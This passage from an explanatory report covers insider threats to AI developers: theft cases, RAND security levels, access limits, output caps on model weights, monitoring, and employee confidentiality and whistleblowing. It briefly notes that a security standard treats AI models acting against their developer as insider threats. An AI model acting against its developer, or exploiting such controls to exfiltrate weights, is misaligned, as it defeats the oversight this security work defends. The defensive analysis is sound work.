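On 24 November Tse changed his mind and held that a case limited to interception did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His remark concerned the charge before him, and a bail hearing does not decide whether Alfozan had spied.

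Alfozan's bond was $1 million. He was to pay half, and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) adds that he may not contact OpenAI employees or look at company information, except for material authorised for his defence.

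Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to leave as before. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. The defence had first asked for a speedy trial, but said after the November ruling that it planned to seek a delay.

### Drives on a flight to Malaysia

A storage drive can carry whole data sets or a finished model. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, because US export rules restrict the sale of such chips to China. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it back to China.

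The journey shows that a few people can carry a very large amount of data across a border as luggage, although it was not a theft because the data belonged to their employer.

The Journal put the contents of the drives at 80 terabytes. The natural reading is that this was the total for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes on each. If each engineer had instead carried 80 terabytes, the total would have been 320, or about 5.3 terabytes per drive. Shops sell hard drives of both sizes, so the hardware does not settle the question. Either way, the time needed to send the data over a network is easy to calculate:

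| Amount of data | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 80 terabytes (all four engineers together) | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| 320 terabytes (80 for each engineer) | 30 days | 3 days |

These times assume that the connection always runs at full speed, which an international one may not. The flight takes about six and a half hours. If the whole trip took a day from door to door, the engineers moved 80 terabytes at the equivalent of 7.4 gigabits per second. They also had to copy the data onto the drives and off again. At 150 megabytes per second, a typical speed for a hard drive, filling one with 1.3 terabytes takes about two and a half hours. All 60 can be filled in that time if they are copied at once, but copying them one after another takes six days.

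Carrying the drives in suitcases was therefore faster than using a one-gigabit connection if the engineers copied many drives at once, but a fast, reliable ten-gigabit connection would have been faster still. For a single model, the difference hardly matters. The one-byte version of Mistral Large 4, at 1.05 terabytes, would take about two hours to copy to a hard drive and two hours and twenty minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

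A thief might also prefer a drive because the data on it does not pass through the network connections that a company monitors for large transfers. The thief would still have to read the whole file out of the system that stores it, which gives the company a separate chance to notice the copying. Device controls and inspections at the door address the remaining step of carrying the drive out.

### Servers that allegedly went to China

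US export rules have also made AI hardware worth smuggling. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds machines with Nvidia's chips. One was a co-founder of the company, another managed sales from its Taiwan office, and the third was an outside broker.

According to the indictment, the defendants sold servers to a company in South-East Asia that served as a front for buyers in China, without the required export licences. Prosecutors said this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They also accused the defendants of using false paperwork and deceiving the people who checked where the servers were. The Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The indictment does not establish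 guilt.

The defendants allegedly misused their authority as insiders to arrange sales and their knowledge of the company's checks. They are not accused of stealing from their employer, since Super Micro was paid for the servers. The injured party was the US government, which had restricted where the chips could go. Searching employees at an exit would not stop a scheme like this, because the servers leave through the loading bay as invoiced shipments.

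### The TSMC case

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced processors. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three of its former employees with obtaining secrets of its 2-nanometre process, its newest chip-making technology.

One of the three had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-factory equipment. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues still at TSMC for confidential technical information, so that his new employer could improve its equipment and win orders for the 2-nanometre production lines. TSMC's own monitoring had picked up unusual activity, which the company reported. In December 2025, prosecutors also charged the subsidiary, saying it had not done enough to prevent the offence. Press reports in April 2026 said a Taiwanese court had sentenced the former engineer to ten years in prison and fined the subsidiary.

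The reported sentence is far longer than Ding's, but the two are for different offences. Taiwan treats the most advanced chip-making methods as a national security matter and punishes their theft under a special law. Like Ding's case, this one involved information, and prosecutors did not accuse the engineers of carrying chips out of the factory.

An AI developer depends on TSMC's employees and a server maker's sales staff for its most important machines, but has no control over either group. If it vets its own staff thoroughly, it can still lose an advantage through a supplier.

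### Hardware on a developer's own premises

There is no publicly documented case of an insider stealing chips or servers from an AI laboratory's premises. Alfozan is accused of bringing a device in, the engineers on the Malaysia flight carried their employer's data, and the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly reached China through sales. A laboratory could have kept such a theft secret, as with stolen weights.

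The way developers use hardware may also make this kind of theft less likely. Large models run on thousands of processors, many of them in data centres owned by cloud companies, and an employee at a developer's office may never go near one. A stolen processor could be resold, but it would not contain the model. A rival laboratory would value a drive with a copy of the weights far more than a few chips, and the drive would be much easier to carry.

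## How do developers guard against their own staff, and how well does it work?

Much of the public guidance on protecting AI models from theft goes back to RAND's 2024 report. It lists ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could manage each one, and describes the protection a developer would need. Later standards and some companies' safety policies have adopted its five security levels.

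### RAND's attack methods and security levels

RAND sorted its 38 methods of attack into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and similar indirect access, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and "human intelligence", which means working through people.

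Insiders can play a part in most of these categories. For example, bribing an engineer falls under the human category, while an employee hiding a device in the building falls under physical access.

RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each attack method was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. The experts gave separate scores for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. If a method scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the security level for that class had to include a defence against it. The scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, which varied more on spying and physical entry than on hacking.

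| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures concerning staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Regular training, monitoring software, test phishing emails |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks, an insider-threat programme, limits on who can reach the weights |
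| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Stricter monitoring, with extra reliability checks for people who have direct access to the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the protected system alone |

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Meeting SL2 is therefore very little evidence that a company can prevent theft by its own employees. RAND adds insiders at SL3, along with criminal gangs, because the two cost about the same to defend against.

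RAND advised developers who wanted to improve quickly to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and have staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. It also advised them to run an insider-threat programme and hire outside experts to attack their defences. At SL3, this testing includes giving the experts an employee's credentials. RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent advice within about a year, but said in 2024 that the leading developers had not yet done so fully.

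### Newer standards for know-how and for SL5

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method from weights to training techniques and design know-how. It identifies 44 methods of attack and describes five parallel levels of protection, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

Developers' main difficulty is that some of the most important techniques in AI are small enough that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Experts in the 2024 study rated threats that work through people, but not the more technical methods, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A stolen technique also stays useful longer than a stolen model, because a rival with enough chips and engineers can apply it to each new model it trains.

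The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is working on the highest level, SL5. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) described a group of about 40 people. The first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. By then, about 100 people were working on its technical side.

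The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips with better security features. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it, though the draft says this does not imply that they endorse all of it. It also counts AI models that act against their developer as insider threats, but leaves defences specific to them for later versions.

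Data-centre guidance now covers insiders too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to sites that train leading models. Draft guidance published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2026 also lists insider threats, according to the law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

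### Vetting

The SL5 draft would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would also interview candidates for the two highest levels and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's SL3 includes screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems.

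Vetting can catch an applicant with a false work history or undisclosed ties to a competitor. It is much weaker against someone who changes after being hired. Linwei Ding's known exchanges with a Chinese recruiter, for example, began after Google hired him.

The draft partly addresses this by requiring people at the third level or above to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Such rules rely on honest answers, and Ding told Google's investigator that he had no other job. But they give a company a clear breach to act on when it learns the truth from another source.

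Private employers also lack information that a government can use to vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether any company could reach SL5 without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme that would include personnel security.

### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation gives each employee access only to the information that their own work needs. For model weights, RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on them through a system that limits what comes out, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. At a company with 5,000 staff, the largest of these groups would be 2 percent of the workforce.

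Letting only 20 people make copies reduces the number of possible thieves and of accounts worth hijacking. It also narrows an investigation, since nobody else could have made an authorised copy. By contrast, Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents he took.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software can reduce the need for direct access by letting researchers adjust a model through an interface that accepts training data and returns results without revealing the weights. RAND notes that many existing research tools instead give their users the full weights.

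Compartmentalisation does not stop employees from stealing what they need access to for their jobs. It also works less well for know-how, which people use in meetings and carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still make it their central principle, because limiting who knows the whole of a technique is one of the few ways to protect it. They expect the strictest levels to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would considerably hamper the research.

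### Approval by two people

A developer can require a second person's consent for the most sensitive actions. RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy of the weights. The SL5 draft suggests enforcing the two-person rule with encryption, by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. It also requires two authorised people to be present in any room that holds the protected systems.

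These rules can stop a lone thief or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, and they can catch honest mistakes. They fail if the two people cooperate, or if the second approves requests without reading them. The US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. RAND's SL4 also delays changes to the software that controls access to the weights, for example by 24 hours, so that other staff can notice and block them.

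Two-person approval covers only the actions for which a company requires it. Companies usually don't require it for reading internal documents, and Ding began by copying documents he was allowed to read.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also cap the speed at which data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Sending out a full copy of the one-byte version of Mistral Large 4, which is 1.05 terabytes, would take about 29 hours at 10 megabytes per second and about 120 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

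RAND's SL4 is stricter still. Its suggested limit on a protected installation's total output over a year is about 5 percent of the size of the weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1.05 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 29 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 120 days |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (about 1.7 kilobytes per second) | 20 years |

If the limit makes a theft take 120 days, the security team has months to notice it, whereas at 29 hours it might have only a weekend. Unlike the other safeguards, a limit built into the hardware slows every transfer, whether or not anyone suspects the person making it.

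Developers have less time to stop a theft than the table suggests, because a thief might want only a compressed version of a model or find part of it useful. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. At a tenth, copying them out under the limit of 100 kilobytes per second would take about 12 days.

The limit also has to cover everyone's combined output. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might be allowed one gigabyte of output a month, for up to 50 accounts. One researcher would need almost 44 years to take out the 525 gigabytes of a four-bit copy, but 50 together could do it in ten and a half months.

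But a model's useful output has to leave by the same route. Language models produce text in pieces of words, each taking up roughly four bytes. At 1.7 kilobytes per second, an installation could send out about 400 pieces a second, enough for about eight conversations at once if each uses 50 a second. That might suit a small research team but not a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

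The SL5 draft is aimed mainly at a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, which makes a low limit easier to accept. It also suggests discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, to reduce traffic. Larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted drives, and the draft acknowledges that this could make training across several data centres impractical.

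Network bandwidth limits do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and they barely slow the transfer of a document of a few kilobytes.

### Logs and false alarms

Logs record who opened or copied what. They can deter theft if employees know about them, and they help investigators reconstruct what happened. But someone has to examine them, and in Ding's case Google did not do so thoroughly until it received a tip.

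RAND's SL3 combines software that looks for unusual behaviour with regular checks by people. RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. Few employees would have an innocent reason to open the decoy, so an alarm is unlikely to be false. But RAND reports that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

Alarms about ordinary behaviour are much less reliable, mainly because thieves are rare. In an invented example, 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are thieves. Its software flags 95 percent of the thieves, which would be an impressive detection rate, and 1 percent of everyone else. It would therefore flag about 50 innocent people along with about 5 thieves.

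| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Innocent staff | 49.95 | 4,945.05 | 4,995 |
| Everyone | 54.7 | 4,945.3 | 5,000 |

The software flags about 5 thieves and 50 innocent people, so only 8.7 percent of its alerts are correct. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about ten innocent employees for every thief. If the software ran every month and its mistakes fell on employees at random each time, it would flag about 570 innocent employees over a year.

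An alert is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of guilt. Investigators can start without confronting anyone, for example by checking whether a current project explains the downloads. A second test as accurate as the first, applied only to those already flagged, would leave an average of about 4.5 thieves and 0.5 innocent people still flagged. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An engineer who downloads hundreds of files for a legitimate project might fail both.

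Too many false alarms can also help the guilty, because investigators who are used to finding innocent explanations may accept one too readily. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding too early, although there is no public evidence that false alarms were the cause.

Colleagues are another source of warnings. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND looked at employees convicted of taking information and found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. That supports training staff to report suspicions, but the figure does not measure how many innocent employees behave the same way. The government guidance in the SL5 draft gives long-running discontent and conflicts with colleagues as examples of warning signs. An employee who keeps objecting to an unsafe release could fit that description.

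### Device rules and searches

Device restrictions target storage drives and recorders. RAND's SL3 calls for frequent checks for intruders, such as every hour, and a thorough search for unauthorised devices about once a month. SL4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks from the area around the weights. At SL5, staff inspect the equipment on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden electronics.

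The SL5 draft adds sealed rooms with no wireless equipment, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops someone from following an authorised colleague in.

Such measures protect only the places where a company applies them. The recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room, where rules written for the area around the weights might not apply. A recorder could also stay in place for weeks between monthly searches. Searching people's belongings is more intrusive than searching a room, and phone inspections are part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

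### What the companies have committed to

In October 2024, Anthropic set out the controls it planned to use against insider threats, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules (Anthropic, 2026). The controls included several clearance levels, temporary access to model weights that required another employee's approval, fake weights as decoys, and searches for listening devices. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding but said many of the controls were already in place.

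These controls belonged to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard that Anthropic applies to models above a certain level of danger. At first, the only insiders excluded from the attackers the standard was meant to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

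Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also pointed out that the policy counted employees as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders could not tell how many employees had such access, and he thought it might be a large share. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and ASL-3 still covered basic insider risk.

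Greenblatt's point about access is more serious. Employees who work with those systems are best placed to take the weights, so a standard that leaves them out applies mainly to people who would first have to get past other controls. Still, a company that states this limit openly does better than one that claims protection it does not have.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now protect against insider threats. The new policy also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). This recommendation is more demanding than a general promise to protect against insiders, but it does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4.

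Outsiders may be able to check some of this. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, and the first has an appendix on the security of the company's model weights. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

Other companies' published frameworks are harder to compare because they use different measures. The versions from 2025 took these approaches:

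- OpenAI called for stronger security for models that it rated as highly capable, including limiting access to what each role needs.
- Google DeepMind matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.
- Meta said it would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and a critical-risk one to a small number of experts.
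- xAI aimed for security good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing.

Google DeepMind chose SL2, which, as RAND defines it, does not cover insiders. Meta's limits on access would reduce insider risk whatever the reason for them. xAI's wording could include a dishonest employee, but it does not specify how much access that employee might already have.

These texts all describe what a company intends, and companies revise them often. RAND recommends a test in which outside experts try to take the weights using an employee's credentials. If a company published the result, that would be better evidence of how well its safeguards work.

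## What do employees promise to keep secret?

Developers rely mainly on contracts to protect knowledge that people carry in their heads, because a limit on outgoing data cannot stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a friend at a rival company. An employee usually signs several contracts when she joins, accepts more rules while she works there, and may get another agreement to sign when she leaves.

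AI developers rarely publish these contracts. Reporters obtained leaked documents in 2024 that detail OpenAI's equity and exit terms at the time. The rest of the table describes common practice at US technology companies, and individual contracts differ.

| Document | What it does | How long it lasts | How the employer enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Forbids disclosing or misusing non-public information | Often as long as the information stays secret, including after the job ends | A lawsuit for damages or a court order |
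| Assignment of inventions | Gives the employer ownership of what the employee invents for it | Covers work done during the job; the transfer is permanent | A lawsuit over ownership |
| Internal information policies | Set who may open, copy or share which material | During the job; the employer can change them | Loss of access, or dismissal |
| Equity terms | Set conditions for keeping and selling shares | Until the holder sells the shares | Cancelling shares or refusing a sale |
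| Exit agreement | Gives up legal claims and may forbid criticism | For life, in OpenAI's former version | Withholding severance pay or equity, or a lawsuit |
| Arbitration clause | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator | Usually continues after the job ends | Asking a court to halt a lawsuit |

Refusing to sign an exit agreement does not cancel the promises an employee made when they joined. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, said he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed on joining.

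An assignment of inventions determines who owns an employee's work. California law lets employees keep an invention that they develop entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or research. A safety researcher working at home who finds a better way to test models would therefore probably not own the method. The assignment doesn't forbid her to discuss it, but the company can claim the right to decide whether she publishes it.

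Internal policies are more detailed than contracts, and a company can usually change them without a new signature. It can also enforce them without going to court, because most US employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not prohibit. OpenAI, for instance, said in October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in Financial Express.

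Arbitration clauses matter mostly once a dispute has begun. Employers like arbitration because it can be quicker and cheaper than a trial. It is also private, so colleagues with the same complaint may never hear of the case. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such clauses as a way for companies to keep disputes out of view.

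### Why equity is the strongest lever

Staff at AI start-ups often take much of their pay as equity that vests gradually, and those who leave do not receive their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months, and no shares vest before six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

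Employees tend to regard vested shares as pay they have already received. This is nearly true at a listed company, where they can generally sell the shares on a stock exchange. A private company's shares aren't traded on an exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares from current and former staff. The company decides when to hold one and may also decide who can take part.

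Suppose a former engineer holds vested shares worth $2 million on paper. If the company excludes her from every tender offer, she still owns the shares but can't sell them to buy a house or pay a lawyer, and the price may fall before she can. To sue her over a leaked document, the company would have to spend money, accept publicity and prove that she broke her contract. Excluding her from a tender offer costs it almost nothing, and she would have to go to court to challenge it.

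Former employees can be unable to sell their shares even when the company makes no threat. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reported on Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares. He could not sell them until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period, called a lock-up, ended. The morning after he announced his departure, Ho said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued. Holding shares they cannot sell evidently does not silence everyone, though Ho criticized valuations rather than safety. A stock market listing would weaken the employer's hold over former staff, who could sell after the lock-up without waiting for a tender offer.

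### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. The exit papers would have barred him from criticising the company for the rest of his life. He refused to sign and expected to lose his vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues valued it at nearly $2 million, and Gantt, a Harvard law student who writes on labour law, at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

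On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made public the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders had trouble counting them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from May 2024, traced the terms back to at least 2017 and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. By then, only five had publicly reported being released from the terms. The estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, so it counts possible signatories rather than known ones. Some people on the list had moved to the US and British government AI safety institutes or to an outside testing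 organisation, where their work could include evaluating OpenAI's models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Four days later Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's share-like equity.

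In April 2023, Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. These papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could sell in a tender offer. His signature does not prove that he had read those passages, since executives sometimes sign long documents that others drafted. Either way, the power to cancel equity was in the company's basic legal papers as well as in a letter from the personnel department.

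The documents also show that OpenAI pressured former employees to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign long, complex agreements. When they asked for more time, its representatives refused or warned that not signing could affect their equity. After one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. That exclusion could have made his shares almost useless to him, while OpenAI could still truthfully deny having taken any.

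OpenAI asked people to promise silence and offered in return only the equity they had already earned. An ordinary severance agreement gives the employee something new, usually money. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team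 had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

OpenAI's promise not to cancel units covered Kokotajlo, who had not signed, but it did not fully settle who could sell them. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This statement covers former staff who join a competitor, but not those who refuse to sign an agreement or who criticise the company.

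### The complaint to the SEC

A former employee may be free to criticise a company but not to give its confidential documents to a regulator. In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint about this kind of restriction with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. A letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

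Senator Grassley, a Republican who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He requested copies of any revised agreements and asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. If employees must ask permission before talking to a regulator, their employer learns of the report in advance, even if it always grants permission.

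The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No result has become public since.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

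- **Criticism:** the company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- **Anonymous reporting:** it will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open discussion:** it will let staff raise risks with those bodies or the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
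- **Disclosure as a last resort:** it will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

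The last principle is the most demanding for an employer, because someone has to judge whether the other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could reasonably worry that an employee who simply lost an argument would conclude that the process had failed. But if the company alone decides whether its process works, an employee it ignores has no remedy.

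OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. Since then, developers have loosened restrictions on criticism more than restrictions on disclosure. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have updated their whistleblowing policies, but that they and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse one of these laws, California's SB 53, in September 2025.

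### Which developers have dropped non-disparagement terms?

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In a July 2024 forum post, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. Anyone who had signed them could now say so, and the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic would keep any non-disparagement promises it had made itself, for example in mutual agreements.

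Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before Google DeepMind, replied that he was under a non-disparagement agreement and had been required to keep it secret. He asked whether Anthropic would still enforce such agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. Anthropic then released him from his agreement entirely, but he noted that its position on other former employees remained unclear. A safety exception leaves former employees unsure whether they may make a criticism that concerns both safety and business, such as a claim that managers rushed a release to please investors.

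Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was a director of global public policy when the company was called Facebook. It obtained an order from an arbitrator that restricts what she can say. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 each time she broke the order, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta says that she signed voluntarily and must keep her promise. Her dispute is not about AI models, but it shows Meta's AI researchers what might happen to someone who breaks such a promise.

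The institute's 2025 review records no comparable release of former staff at Google DeepMind or xAI. Without published contracts, this doesn't show whether either company uses such clauses.

A company can also write into its whistleblowing policy that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not block safety reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight developers on whether they had done so explicitly. Three received 10, 7 and 7 points, and the other five received none. A company that received no points may have no published policy, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that it would punish such a report. But an employee who reads her contract and finds no exception has good reason to assume that it forbids everything it appears to forbid.

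### The employers' case for confidentiality

A developer that spends months finding a better training method loses its advantage if a departing researcher explains it to a rival. Trade secret law also expects companies to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets, and confidentiality agreements count among those steps. Critics of the companies also accept their interest in confidentiality. Gantt, who wants stronger whistleblower laws, calls it legitimate, and the "Right to Warn" signatories allowed for it in their principles.

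A developer has security reasons to restrict even information that has no commercial value. An employee who publishes a test report may not know which detail an attacker was missing. For example, she might remove the dangerous test questions but leave in a description of the software that protects the model's weights.

Customers such as hospitals, law firms and government offices may send a developer sensitive material on condition that it stays private. The developer can keep that promise only if its staff are bound by it too. This directly affects safety work, because the record of a model's dangerous answer may also contain the customer's question.

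Confidentiality can also help people disagree. A researcher may be more willing to call a colleague's safety test worthless in an internal message if she does not expect the message to appear in a newspaper. In its October 2026 statement, reported by Financial Express, OpenAI described its internal debates as "often spirited and highly critical" and said its work required a high degree of trust. The researchers it had dismissed warned that their dismissals could discourage this kind of openness. Staff who fear punishment for an objection are unlikely to write it down, even in a confidential discussion.

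These reasons support keeping particular information secret, but they do not justify forbidding criticism based on public facts. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing a training method, a customer's data or a colleague's private message. The better argument for a non-disparagement clause is that after a dispute, both sides may want to avoid further conflict, and one can pay the other to agree to that. This could justify a mutual clause in exchange for new severance money. It does not justify OpenAI's former terms, which required lifelong silence in return for equity that people had already earned.

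## When does general law protect an employee who breaks confidentiality?

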